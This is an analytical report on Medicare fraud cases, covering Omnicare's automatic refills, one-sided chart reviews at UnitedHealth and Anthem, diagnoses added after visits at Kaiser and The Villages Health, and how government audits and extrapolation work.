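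Patients may still have been harmed, even though nobody proved it in court. The government could win by proving false claims and a financial loss, so its complaint described risks to patients rather than injuries. According to the complaint, Omnicare supplied a woman in a Massachusetts rest home with risperidone, an antipsychotic, for more than two years based on an unsigned form. It also kept supplying a man in Sacramento with carbamazepine, a seizure drug that requires blood tests to avoid poisoning, for five months after his prescription expired. The complaint doesn't say whether either patient was injured or whether a doctor was monitoring them anyway.

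A modest number of injuries would have outweighed the financial loss. If a serious fall or poisoning costs $500,000, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 271 of them would equal the $135.6 million loss, or one injury for every 12,300 false claims. The homes on the government's OmniDX and cycle fill lists had about 48,000 Medicare patients, so 271 injuries would mean about one patient in 180, spread over several years. Most assisted living residents are 85 or older, and an extra fall among them would be hard to distinguish from other falls.

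The rollovers may also have prevented some harm. Elderly people can become ill when they run out of a drug, and automatic refills may have kept some of them supplied when a doctor's office failed to answer a fax. The net effect on health could therefore be less harmful than the complaint suggests, or even positive.

Medicare probably has the data to estimate how many injuries the automatic refills caused. Omnicare changed the Retirement setting at hundreds of homes during 2015 and 2016, and its records should show when each home changed. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for falls, low blood sugar and kidney injury before and after each change, using homes that already had the right setting as a comparison group. They would need to account for the fact that pharmacies with careless settings may have been careless in other ways. Without such a study, the lack of proven injuries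 is only weak evidence that few occurred.

### Bankruptcy and settlement

In August 2025 McMahon refused to overturn the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS, Omnicare Unable to Knock Out $949 Million Fraud Ruling* (2025). Both companies appealed. On 22 September Omnicare filed for bankruptcy in Texas and listed the judgment as its largest unsecured debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS’s Omnicare Files Bankruptcy After $949 Million Judgment* (2025).

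The companies disclosed a settlement with the Justice Department on 1 July 2026. The government is to receive at least $440 million, or about $132 for each false claim, and neither company admits liability or wrongdoing, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Long Litigation Nears an End* (2026). CVS is to pay $130 million soon after the agreement takes effect. At least another $310 million is to come from Omnicare's bankruptcy estate by March 2028, a deadline reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CVS' Omnicare unit agrees to $440M settlement with DOJ*. Goodwin notes that CVS must make up any shortfall. The government may also collect whatever remains in the estate, up to the full judgment with interest. The settlement requires the companies to drop their appeals, so no higher court will review McMahon's reasoning about the penalties in this case.

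The minimum payment is about 3.2 times the loss the jury found. If a company kept the whole $41 from each invalid refill, a sanction of that size would make the practice unprofitable only if the chance of being caught was above roughly 31%. Omnicare had to buy the drugs it dispensed, so it kept less than $41 and the real threshold is lower. Omnicare also lost its business, most of which GenieRx agreed to buy for $250 million.

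Judge Stacey Jernigan approved the bankruptcy plan at a hearing on 17 September 2026. Bondoro's *Omnicare*, a summary of the plan, puts the government's recognised claim at $952.7 million and says the government agreed to wait until ordinary unsecured creditors had been paid or had money set aside for them. *Judge approves CVS unit Omnicare’s bankruptcy plan* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Omnicare's lawyer said the plan would pay all creditors in full and take effect in October. For the government, "in full" probably means the amount the settlement guarantees. The $250 million sale price has to cover a bankruptcy loan of up to $110 million and the ordinary creditors before any of it goes to the government, so even the estate's $310 million share may depend on other assets or on CVS.

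## Chart reviews that looked for missed payments but not for overpayments

Omnicare collected money it was not owed because its software ignored the limits on prescriptions. A Medicare Advantage insurer can collect too much even when every diagnosis code it adds to its members' records is correct, if it searches only for mistakes that lowered its payments and leaves alone those that raised them.

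Lawyers call a chart review one-sided when it looks for missed payments but not for overpayments. The Justice Department has sued two large insurers, UnitedHealth and Anthem (now Elevance Health), over such reviews. Neither case has gone to trial. In the UnitedHealth case, the government has struggled to show that any particular code was wrong.

### Two lists of codes

Doctors often leave diagnoses off their claims because their pay usually depends on the services they perform, not on how ill the patient is. Each omission can reduce what Medicare pays the insurer, so the insurer collects members' medical records, or charts, and has coders or software reread them.

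The insurer then has two lists of codes for the same visit, the doctor's and the reviewer's. If a code appears only on the reviewer's list, the doctor missed it, and the insurer submits it for payment. The chart may not support codes that appear only on the doctor's list. In a two-sided review, the insurer checks these codes too and deletes any the chart doesn't support. In a one-sided review, it leaves them in place, and Medicare keeps paying for them.

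*Special Master's Report and Recommendation Regarding Motion for Summary Judgment* (Segal, 2025) describes UnitedHealth's chart reviews, in which coders generally read the charts "blind", without seeing the doctor's codes. For visits from 2014 to 2016, a second coder reread some of the charts, also blind. Blind reading prevented coders from copying the doctor's codes, but it also meant that no coder considered whether those codes were right.

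Anthem's reviewers were also human coders. The automated step came afterwards, when Medicare's formula calculated payments from the submitted codes, normally without anyone at the agency opening a chart.

### Correct codes and a wrong total

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 members, and the charts show that 2,000 of them have a condition for which Medicare pays an extra $3,000 a year. Doctors report it for 1,800 of these members and forget the other 200. They also report it for 200 members whose charts don't support it. Medicare therefore pays for 2,000 cases, which is the right number, although 400 members are coded incorrectly.

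| What the insurer corrects | Members with a wrong record | Cases Medicare pays for | Payment | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 2,000 | $6.0 million | None |
| Omissions only | 200 | 2,200 | $6.6 million | $600,000 too much |
| Unsupported codes only | 200 | 1,800 | $5.4 million | $600,000 too little |
| Both | 0 | 2,000 | $6.0 million | None |

The one-sided review halves the number of wrong records, and every code it adds is correct, but it creates an overpayment of $600,000. The overpayment recurs each year because doctors keep making both kinds of mistake and the insurer corrects only those that left it underpaid.

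A review doesn't have to be perfect to avoid this. If omissions and unsupported codes are equally common, with n of each, and each code is worth v, then

overpayment = v × n × (a − d),

where a is the share of omissions that the insurer finds and d is the share of unsupported codes that it deletes. A careless review that catches half of each leaves the total correct. A review that finds 80% of the omissions and deletes nothing costs Medicare $480,000 in this example.

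### United States ex rel. Poehling v. UnitedHealth

Benjamin Poehling, a former UnitedHealth employee, filed a whistleblower suit in 2011, and the Justice Department took it over in 2017. According to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*, the department alleges that UnitedHealth gained more than $7.2 billion from chart reviews between 2009 and 2016, and that Medicare would have paid $2.1 billion less if the company had deleted unsupported codes.

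The government sued over the $2.1 billion that UnitedHealth allegedly had a duty to return. It does not object to the codes that the company added. By the government's figures, a review that looked for both missed payments and overpayments would still have brought UnitedHealth about $5.1 billion. The omissions were worth more than three times as much as the allegedly unsupported codes, so the two kinds of mistake were less evenly matched than in the example.

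UnitedHealth asked the government to name every code the company should have deleted, and the government listed 27,937,651. Doctors had reported these codes, UnitedHealth's coders had not reported them after reading the charts, and the company had left them in place. Most made no difference to what Medicare paid. Medicare sorts diagnosis codes into categories and pays the same amount for any code in a category, so deleting one diabetes code doesn't change the payment if another in the same category remains. Craig Garthwaite, the government's expert, found 1.97 million codes that did affect payment, about 7% of the list. The alleged loss averages about $1,070 for each of those 1.97 million codes.

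Neither Garthwaite nor anyone else on the government's side opened a chart. Garthwaite assumed a doctor's code was unsupported whenever UnitedHealth's coder had not also reported it.

In March 2025 Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge advising the court as special master, recommended judgment for UnitedHealth without a trial. She concluded that the government had no evidence that any particular code was wrong. Even the government's coding expert had conceded that a competent coder might miss a valid code because the chart was long, complicated or incomplete. UnitedHealth added that coders may struggle with a doctor's handwriting or run out of time. Without the charts, a jury could not tell whether the doctor or the coder had made the mistake.

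### What a coder's silence proves

Segal was right that a code's absence from the coders' list doesn't prove an error, but it can be strong evidence of one. Suppose doctors submit 100,000 codes, of which 5,000 are unsupported. Coders reread the charts and report none of those 5,000, but they also miss 5% of the valid codes, which is 4,750. About 51% of the 9,750 codes they didn't report are unsupported, compared with 5% of all the codes submitted. If the coders miss 20% of the valid codes, only about 21% of the unreported codes are unsupported. Garthwaite's calculation assumed that all unreported codes were unsupported.

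The government also pointed out that coders had read many charts twice. If each coder independently misses 5% of the valid codes, 95% of the codes that both fail to report are unsupported. But their mistakes are probably correlated, since a missing page or an illegible note could cause both to miss the same code.

Some of the codes on the government's list had already gone through a better test, because CMS's audits of some UnitedHealth plans happened to cover about 6,500 of them. CMS's coders found support in the charts for about 89% of those codes. UnitedHealth's coders could still have been good at their jobs. If only 1% of doctors' codes are unsupported and coders miss 8% of the valid ones, about 89% of the codes the coders don't report will be valid.

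The government replied that 6,500 codes out of 28 million were too few to be statistically significant. That objection is weak, because a random sample of 6,500 would give the true share to within about one percentage point, however long the list. A stronger objection would have been that the sample wasn't random, because CMS had chosen certain contracts and members for other reasons. UnitedHealth also supplied the charts, so a code might have passed because of a record that the company's own reviewer never saw.

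If 11% of the 1.97 million codes were unsupported, the overpayment would be roughly $230 million. That is far below $2.1 billion but more than the loss the jury found in the Omnicare case.

UnitedHealth had offered to hand over all of the roughly 21 million charts its coders had reviewed, which would have taken eight months. The government declined and asked UnitedHealth to say which codes on the list were supported. Segal twice refused to order UnitedHealth to do this, because the government had to prove its own case. She also noted that the government had never explained why it didn't read even a sample of the charts. At the final hearing, the government proposed to rely on testimony from UnitedHealth's coders, but it had never questioned them under oath or listed them as witnesses.

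### What UnitedHealth told Medicare

Segal's second reason would defeat the case even if many of the codes were wrong. The False Claims Act's rule on keeping overpayments applies only to a company that acts "knowingly and improperly". The Justice Department argued that an insurer acts this way if it ignores signs of an overpayment and keeps the money. Segal read "improperly" as requiring some kind of deception and found none, because UnitedHealth had told CMS what it was doing.

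In January 2014 CMS proposed a rule that would have required insurers to design their chart reviews to find overpayments as well as missed payments. UnitedHealth asked to meet the agency's leaders and did so that April. CMS dropped the proposal in May. A CMS official described the industry's reaction as an "uproar", according to KFF Health News. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds Killed Plan To Curb Medicare Advantage Overbilling After Industry Opposition*, Erin Fuse Brown, a professor at Brown University, said that saving taxpayers money was evidently not enough reason for CMS to face the insurers' anger.

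UnitedHealth told CMS in a 2015 email that it used to check some charts for unsupported codes and delete the ones it found, but had stopped after the agency withdrew the rule. It sent a similar email in 2016. CMS never endorsed the decision but continued to pay the company.

The government also wanted a ruling that it did not have to prove materiality, meaning that UnitedHealth's conduct could have influenced the payments. Segal recommended against that ruling. Under a 2016 Supreme Court decision, a requirement is probably not material if the government knows that a company is violating it and pays anyway. Medicare's tolerance of the practice therefore gives the insurers evidence that they hid nothing and that the agency didn't mind.

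Segal's reading of "improperly" is open to challenge. A federal court in New York held in 2015 that a company can violate this provision by doing nothing after someone warns it of a possible overpayment. Segal found that decision unpersuasive. Her finding on the missing evidence doesn't depend on how "improperly" is read, so UnitedHealth could still win if a court rejected its argument about deception.

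The Justice Department objected to Segal's report on 2 April 2025, and the parties scheduled a hearing for 5 June, according to Arnold & Porter's *End of an Era* (2025). The decision is up to District Judge Fernando Olguin. No ruling by him has been found, so the report is still only a recommendation.

### United States v. Anthem

The Justice Department made much the same complaint when it sued Anthem in New York in March 2020 over codes for visits from 2012 to 2015. *Justice Department can question former Elevance exec in Medicare Advantage fraud case*, from Becker's, reports the allegation that Anthem used chart reviews to find additional codes but knowingly failed to delete inaccurate ones, and that the program brought in more than $100 million a year in some periods.

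Blalack (2026), a lawyer for Anthem, told the court in a letter that a vendor's coders read selected charts and reported the codes they found. Anthem submitted the codes it had not already submitted, and did not use the results to audit the doctors. Blalack also wrote that the company lacked the data systems to compare the doctors' codes with the coders', and that its competitors worked the same way.

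Anthem must have made part of this comparison to know which of the coders' findings were new. Looking for unsupported codes is harder because a diagnosis missing from one chart may be supported by the record of another visit, so the insurer has to match each claim to the right chart. UnitedHealth's 2015 email suggests that a large insurer could do this for at least some charts.

The insurers also rely on testimony from former CMS officials. Sean Creighton testified in both lawsuits that CMS did not require two-sided reviews and that he had told insurers so, according to Bowman (2026), another of Anthem's lawyers. His testimony is important evidence of what insurers believed at the time, but he later worked for the vendor that ran Anthem's reviews, so the government could question his independence. His testimony also doesn't settle what an insurer must do once it has reason to think a particular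 code is wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the 60-day deadline for returning overpayments applies once an insurer learns that a diagnosis lacks support. Insurers and the government still disagree about when an insurer counts as having learned this.

Cheri Rice, a former deputy director of the Medicare division at CMS, testified in August 2025 about the agency's response to the lawsuit. As far as she knew, CMS had never cancelled an Anthem contract, rejected a bid, taken back money or even called to complain about the chart reviews. She also said her understanding of the law was that CMS could not fine a plan for false diagnosis data unless the conduct harmed patients. If so, the agency had few penalties available for errors that cost taxpayers money without harming patients.

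In May 2026 the court ordered Peter Haytaian, a former head of Anthem's government business, to answer questions for three and a half hours. Haytaian says he had only high-level oversight. Anthem must also produce its revenue forecasts, its board minutes and the incentive criteria for 27 employees who worked on risk adjustment and chart reviews. These documents could show what Anthem's managers expected from the program and whether they discussed deleting codes.

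*Scheduling Order* (Parker, 2026) set deadlines of 20 November 2026 for gathering facts and 2 August 2027 for finishing with expert witnesses. A trial is therefore unlikely before late 2027, more than seven years after the government sued and at least twelve after the visits in question.

### Seven years of flash drives

Anthem changed its reviews after a federal appeals court held in 2016 that one-sided reviews can make an insurer's annual certification of its data false. It built systems to compare the doctors' codes with the coders' codes. When a coder had not confirmed a doctor's code, Anthem labelled it "potentially unverified" and put it on a list for CMS. It sent the first list on 13 November 2018.

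According to CMS's *Notice of Imposition of Intermediate Sanctions* (2026), Elevance had sent seven letters of this kind by October 2025, covering visits from 2015 to April 2023. CMS replied six times, telling the company to enter corrections in the agency's electronic systems. In October 2024, CMS stated outright that encrypted files did not satisfy the company's obligations, but Elevance sent another flash drive a year later.

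The format affected who kept the money. Deleting a code through the official system is part of the process for returning an overpayment. Elevance instead gave CMS a list on a flash drive, which left the payment with Elevance unless the agency acted, and asked the agency not to take any money back. From Elevance's point of view, it had disclosed its doubts and did not owe money for codes that might well be valid. Blalack says that the company repeatedly asked for a meeting, that CMS never agreed to one, and that the agency could have deleted the codes itself.

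On 27 February 2026 CMS announced that it would stop Elevance from enrolling new Medicare Advantage members or marketing to them, starting on 31 March. CMS called the company's conduct "substantial and persistent noncompliance" and accused Elevance of certifying each year that its data were accurate while knowing that some codes were unsupported.

CMS's notice relies on the same inference that failed in the UnitedHealth case. Elevance had written that it could not verify the codes, or that they "might not be verifiable", and CMS treated this as knowledge that the charts did not support them. CMS's position is stronger than the Justice Department's was against UnitedHealth, because Elevance itself had compared the two lists and singled out these codes. But a code that one coder did not report may still be valid.

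Elevance had much to lose from a ban on new members, and it soon began to comply. Elevance Health (2026) announced in March that CMS had moved the deadline to 30 May and exempted some plans. In April its chief financial officer disclosed that the company had set aside $935 million, its best estimate of what the dispute could cost (Becker's, *Elevance sets aside $935M over Medicare Advantage enrollment threat*). On 27 May it wired CMS $342 million.

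Schulte (2026), in *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe*, wrote that Elevance's payment seemed to be the first time CMS had successfully pressed a Medicare Advantage insurer to make such a repayment. He attributed the amount to government audits. But John Scott, the agency's enforcement director, wrote in *Elevance Health, Inc. Corrective Action Progress* (2026) that the amount was based on "auditable estimates", which Elevance itself had to report.

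The $342 million may not be the whole cost. CMS originally called for estimates only for visits before 2019 and for contracts that had ended. For later visits under active contracts, Elevance had to correct the codes in the ordinary payment systems. Those corrections could account for some of the remaining $593 million in the company's reserve, but no public breakdown confirms this. In July, Scott (2026) told the company in *Elevance Health, Inc. Corrective Action Completion* that it had completed every step, that the sanctions would not take effect and that CMS had closed the matter. No court ruled on whether the codes were unsupported.

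The dispute has since become part of the lawsuit, even though Anthem says none of the codes on the flash drives are at issue there. Two weeks after the notice, the Justice Department listed the notice as evidence that CMS cares about unsupported codes. Anthem accuses the government of creating it to serve as that evidence, and points to Scott's testimony on 10 February 2026. Scott first said he had never received a referral to end a plan's contract over inaccurate diagnosis data. After a break spent with the government's lawyers, he added that his office had recently received one. The timing is suspicious, but CMS had been telling Elevance to correct its data since 2019, and the latest flash drive had arrived only four months earlier. The government's lawyers answered that a fraud case is the wrong place to contest the sanction, according to Becker's *Elevance pays CMS $342M amid Medicare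 Advantage sanctions threat*.

In July, Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker refused to let Anthem obtain certain material about evidence the government plans to use. Anthem (2026) has asked the district judge to overrule her.

### Proving errors in bulk

The government could prove millions of false claims against Omnicare partly because dates and refill counts show whether a prescription has run out, and a computer can check them for every claim. But an unsupported diagnosis looks the same in the payment data as a valid one, so someone has to read the chart. At ten minutes each, reading UnitedHealth's 21 million charts would take 3.5 million hours.

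An expert could estimate the share of unsupported codes to within about five percentage points by checking 400 chosen at random from the 1.97 million that affected payment. At the same speed, reviewing one chart per code would take less than two weeks of full-time work. A sample drawn years later can show how many codes were wrong, but it cannot show that the insurer knew this when it kept the money, and the False Claims Act requires that knowledge too.

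UnitedHealth could have settled the question much earlier by sending each disputed chart back to a coder and asking whether it supported the doctor's code. If this cost $10 a chart, checking 1.97 million codes would have cost about $20 million, or 1% of the alleged overpayment. But the company had no financial reason to check. If 11% of the codes were unsupported, each $10 check would have cost it another $117 on average in lost payments. Searching for missed codes also costs money, but each one found brings in revenue.

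This is the strongest argument for putting the burden on insurers, as the abandoned rule of 2014 would have done. CMS's sanction had a similar effect and produced $342 million in three months, while the Poehling lawsuit has gone on for 15 years. But such a threat can also make an insurer pay too much. If most of Elevance's unverified codes were valid, as most of the audited UnitedHealth codes were, much of the money it returned was for illnesses that its members had. Settlements also leave doubt about how much of the money was for invalid codes. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve allegations that it had submitted inaccurate codes or failed to withdraw them, according to Becker's *Aetna to pay $118M to resolve Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*.

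CMS has also proposed to stop paying for diagnoses that come from a chart review and have no connection to a medical claim, according to a news summary in KFF Health News' *CMS Suspends Elevance From Medicare Advantage Plans, Cites Noncompliance*. This would avoid some of these disputes. In the invented example, if the change excluded all 200 added codes, the payment would return to the correct $6 million, although 400 members would again have the wrong code. The total would be correct only because doctors' omissions and unsupported codes were equally common in that example. In the government's figures for UnitedHealth, omissions were worth far more than unsupported codes, so ignoring chart reviews would leave out billions of dollars' worth of documented illness. That might still be fair, since Medicare measures risk scores against traditional Medicare, where doctors also leave out diagnoses.

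## Diagnoses added after the visit, and the audits that test them

Even if Medicare ignored chart reviews, an insurer could still ask a doctor to add a diagnosis to the record of an old visit, so that the diagnosis appears to come from that visit. Two large settlements in 2026 concerned such additions. In January, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which combines health plans with the medical groups that treat their members, agreed to pay $556 million. In August, The Villages Health, a group of clinics in a Florida retirement community, settled for $541.5 million. Neither admitted liability.

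### Kaiser's search for missing diagnoses

An addendum is a note that a doctor adds to the record after a visit, usually to correct a mistake or clear up a contradiction. The Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser used addenda to add about half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018, and that these diagnoses brought in roughly $1 billion, or about $2,000 each. These totals seem to cover every diagnosis added this way, including any valid ones.

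According to the complaint, algorithms did much of the searching, and human reviewers also read charts. The algorithms scanned patients' electronic records for words, laboratory results, drugs and other signs of illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed. Kaiser's Southern California region developed a version that could interpret ordinary written notes, and Kaiser later extended it to every region. Another program, called "refresh", listed diagnoses from roughly the past three years that nobody had recorded in the current year.

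Refresh was partly sensible, because Medicare needs a new record of each diagnosis every year, and a patient who has diabetes in December still has it in January. Before a visit, Kaiser gave the doctor a list of old diagnoses to consider, and the records system marked the ones that affected payment with a "pushpin". The doctor could press a button to copy an old diagnosis into the visit record.

The government's case concerned diagnoses that the doctor hadn't recorded at the visit. Staff sent her a query, a message prompting her to add the diagnosis by addendum, often months later. Kaiser allegedly tracked how doctors responded, set targets and tied some bonuses to the results. It also held "coding parties", where doctors worked through lists of diagnoses in a room together.

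The doctor was the last check on the software, which allegedly made many mistakes. An algorithm might flag a patient as obese at the start of the year, and Kaiser would suggest the diagnosis months later even if she had lost the weight before her visit. In Colorado, staff suggested obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder found only in obese people, for all patients on oxygen, including some who weren't obese.

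In Northern California, a doctor could refuse a suggestion only by writing a justification, known as a "stop prompt", that other employees had to approve. Accepting was easier and, as with Omnicare's refill settings, the easier choice brought in money. If accepting takes ten seconds and refusing takes five minutes, a doctor with 200 suggestions could accept them all in 33 minutes but would need almost 17 hours to refuse them all.

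The algorithms also searched only for diagnoses that would increase Kaiser's payments. Two auditors discussed searching for a condition that is linked to a deadly cancer but would not have raised payments. A manager replied that "our strategy is to only explore data mining suggestions" for conditions in the government's payment models. Kaiser also treated some patients in traditional Medicare, but did not run the algorithms on their records. If these claims are true, they are good evidence that the programs were meant to increase payments, though they don't show that any particular diagnosis was false.

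Each diagnosis was a small matter, but by 2015 Kaiser had calculated that raising its average risk score by 0.01 was worth more than $80 million. The average rose from around 0.90 in most regions in 2004 to 1.16 by 2014, an increase of about 29%.

The government alleged that Kaiser submitted two kinds of false code, some for illnesses that patients didn't have and others for real illnesses that Medicare's rules did not allow it to submit because they played no part in the visit. The court let the government pursue both theories, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). The second kind resembles Omnicare's refills of drugs that patients needed, since Medicare would have owed the money if the doctor had dealt with the condition at the visit. Kaiser said the case involved a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente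 To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. That defence is reasonable for real illnesses recorded against the wrong visit, but poor for illnesses that patients didn't have.

Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in coding, filed the first whistleblower suit in 2013. In 2011 she had written to executives that more than half of the doctors told her they felt "forced" to add diagnoses. She and James Taylor, a former Kaiser physician, will share $95 million of the settlement. Mintz's *Medicare Advantage Under the Microscope* reports that $278 million of the settlement counts as restitution, which is half the total and about 28% of the alleged $1 billion. That percentage may be low because some of the diagnoses were valid, because the government risked losing at trial, or both.

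### Sprints at The Villages Health

The facts are better established in the Florida case, because the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists many that The Villages Health does not dispute. Insurers paid the group a percentage of what they received from Medicare, according to Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026), so extra diagnoses increased both the insurers' income and the group's. Consultants told the group in 2016 and 2019 that it was "undercoding", and a major insurer had paid part of the bill for one of those consultants.

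From April 2020, employees inserted diagnoses into the records of past visits. Sometimes they also added sentences purporting to show that the doctor had monitored or treated the condition. In March 2021 they began "sprints", in which they edited records to add specific diagnoses. The agreed facts attribute these edits to employees and don't mention any software that chose the diagnoses.

A doctor had to accept each addition. If the doctor who had seen the patient no longer worked there, the chief medical officer or another doctor decided instead. In the sprints, staff approached only doctors who had already said they were willing to use the code. Their approval is weak evidence that a patient had the illness, because the group never asked the doctors most likely to object.

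In August 2024 the group hired lawyers to investigate. It stopped both practices, and in December it reported itself to the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services. A consultant drew a random sample of 100 patients for each of four years and compared the conditions submitted for payment with the group's medical records.

| Year of visits | Conditions checked | Unsupported | Share of payments in error | Estimated overpayment to insurers |
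|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 318 | 28.6% | 15.9% | $49 million |
| 2021 | 378 | 35.4% | 22.9% | $90 million |
| 2022 | 395 | 41.5% | 21.8% | $109 million |
| 2024 | 381 | 50.7% | 21.3% | $99 million |

A separate review of 2023 added $70 million, bringing the total to about $416 million. The insurers had passed on an estimated $361 million of that to The Villages Health. The share of payments in error is smaller than the share of unsupported conditions because part of each payment depends on the patient's age, sex and properly documented illnesses. The unsupported share rose by 22 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, far more than chance would explain in samples of this size.

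Some of the unsupported conditions may have been real, because the consultant did not count amendments made more than 90 days after a visit as support and did not look at records from doctors outside the group. Other entries are harder to excuse because they treat a drug or a risk as if it were a disease. In their notes, doctors justified a diagnosis of a platelet disorder by saying that the patient took aspirin or a blood thinner, and one of immune deficiency by saying that diabetes can increase the risk of infection. Kaiser's algorithms searched for similar clues, but people can evidently make this mistake without an algorithm.

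| | Kaiser affiliates | The Villages Health |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2009–2018 | 2020–2024 |
| Who proposed the diagnoses | Algorithms and staff, allegedly | Staff |
| Who approved them | The patient's doctor | The patient's doctor, or a colleague if she had left |
| How the government learned of it | Whistleblowers | The group's own disclosure |
| Payments at issue | About $1 billion for all added diagnoses | $416 million for unsupported codes |
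| Settlement | $556 million, twice the restitution | $541.5 million, 1.5 times the group's estimated gain |

The government gave The Villages Health credit for disclosing the problem and cooperating, which probably explains the lower multiple. The government may not collect the full $541.5 million from the group, which filed for bankruptcy in July 2025. That sum is a claim on the bankruptcy estate, and any money the insurers return to Medicare reduces the claim. Sidley reports that all three insurers involved were returning overpayments.

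### How an audit works

The consultant's sampling in Florida followed the usual method for an upcoding audit. The auditor draws a random sample, coders check each code against the medical record, and the auditor works out how much Medicare overpaid for the sample. In the final step, called extrapolation, the auditor uses that result to estimate the overpayment for everyone the sample represents.

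The Inspector General's office uses this method on insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Priority Health* (2026) covers a Michigan insurer's plan. The auditors first searched the payment data for ten patterns that suggest a wrong code. One was an acute stroke recorded on one claim from a doctor, with no matching hospital claim. People who are having a stroke usually go to hospital, so the doctor probably meant that the patient had had a stroke in the past. Another was breast cancer recorded on one claim, with no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy in the six months before or after.

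| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Medicare's payments to the plan for 2018 and 2019 | About $2.1 billion |
| Enrollee-years with a suspicious code | 2,515 |
| Payments tied to those codes | $5,876,059 |
| Enrollee-years in the sample | 300 |
| Unsupported | 252 (84%) |
| Net overpayment in the sample | $828,010 |
| Estimated overpayment for all 2,515, at least | $4,479,698 |

An enrollee-year is one member with one type of suspicious diagnosis in one payment year. An independent coder read the records, and the diagnosis passed if the coder found support for it. Otherwise, a second coder read the same records, and a supervisor settled any disagreement. The procedure favours the insurer, since nobody rechecks a code that the first coder accepts. Even so, all 30 stroke codes and all 30 breast cancer codes failed. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had the lowest failure rate, at 14 out of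 30.

The ten groups differed in size, but the auditors sampled 30 cases from each, so they had to extrapolate each group separately. The stroke cases had a net overpayment of $53,530, an average of $1,784. Multiplied by the 473 enrollee-years in that group, this comes to about $844,000. The same calculation for heart attacks gives $1,441 × 627, or about $904,000. Multiplying the average for the whole sample, $2,760, by all 2,515 enrollee-years would give $6.9 million, more than Medicare had paid for all of these codes, because the sample contained a disproportionate number of expensive diagnoses.

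HHS OIG allowed for sampling error in the insurer's favor by using the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, a figure designed to fall below the true overpayment 95% of the time. Priority disputed 20 of the findings and supplied more information. The coders reversed five, which reduced the estimate by about $96,000.

### Why 84% is not an overall error rate

The auditors picked these codes because they looked wrong, so the 84% mainly measures how well they chose. The codes accounted for less than 0.3% of what Medicare paid the plan, and the audit can't be used to estimate errors in the rest.

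Estimating an overall rate requires a random sample of all members. CMS takes one each year, which is how it arrived at the 6.1% rate given earlier. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM) Fiscal Year 2025* gives the previous year's rate as 5.6%. It also reports a gross error of $23.7 billion and a net error of $19.2 billion. If the gross figure is the sum of overpayments and underpayments and the net figure is the difference, plans received about $21.4 billion too much and $2.2 billion too little. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that improper payments are not a measure of fraud.

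Priority complained that HHS OIG had looked for overpayments and ignored diagnoses that the insurer had failed to submit. Such an audit is one-sided in the opposite direction from the chart review, and the objection has some merit. HHS OIG replied that its task was to check the codes Priority had submitted. That is a fair answer about whether those codes were right, but it does not establish that Medicare overpaid Priority overall.

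The targeted audits are more useful for prevention. Payment data alone seldom reveal an unsupported diagnosis, but acute stroke codes without a hospital claim are an exception. In May 2026, HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) extended the stroke test to many insurers. All 97 sampled enrollees had an unsupported code, according to Mondaq's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report*. If the sample was random, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such codes are valid. Insurers or CMS could automatically hold every code that fits the pattern until someone has read the record. The same sort of edit already rejects a ferritin test with the wrong diagnosis.

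### Extrapolation in court

HHS OIG can only recommend a refund, and CMS decides what to collect. CMS also runs its own audits, known as risk adjustment data validation. In 2023 it issued a rule that allowed it to extrapolate from these audits, starting with payments for 2018.

Extrapolation can greatly increase what an insurer owes. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Plan* covered 2017 and 2018. For 2017, when the rule did not allow extrapolation, the auditors asked for only the $274,151 in overpayments they had found in the sampled records. For 2018, they extrapolated from the sample and asked for an estimated $6.5 million, nearly 24 times as much.

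An audit hardly deters insurers unless CMS extrapolates the sample's error rate to the whole plan. Suppose CMS checks 200 members of a plan with 100,000. An unsupported code worth $3,000 has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample, so the insurer repays an average of $6 for each such code it submits, unless the government also brings a case under the False Claims Act.

Humana sued, and in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that the final version was not a "logical outgrowth" of the one CMS had proposed, so the public had not had a fair chance to comment. CMS appealed on 21 November 2025. Mintz wrote that, as of January 2026, with the appeal pending, CMS could recover money only for errors in the records it had checked. The ruling disrupted a plan CMS had announced in May 2025 to audit all 550 or so contracts every year, more than six times the usual number,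 and to clear the backlog for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. Mintz thought CMS was far behind schedule.

In March 2026, HHS OIG acknowledged the ruling but still recommended that Priority refund the full extrapolated amount, leaving CMS to decide how much to collect. Priority argues that the law lets Medicare's contractors extrapolate only after the government has found a sustained or high level of error, or after training has failed to fix the problem. The Texas court decided the case on procedure, so CMS could propose a similar rule even if it loses its appeal.

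The insurers' most interesting objection is that audits can leave them underpaid, because the price Medicare sets for a diagnosis already reflects wrong codes. Medicare bases that price on the codes and spending of people in traditional Medicare, and nobody audits those codes for this purpose. Suppose 1,000 of those people have a certain code, but only 900 have the illness, which costs $3,000 a year to treat. The average extra cost per person with the code is then $2,700, so Medicare pays private plans that amount. A plan with 1,000 such codes and the same error rate receives $2.7 million, which is what it costs to treat its 900 ill members. If Medicare then audits the plan and takes back the payments for the 100 wrong codes, the plan is $270,000 short.

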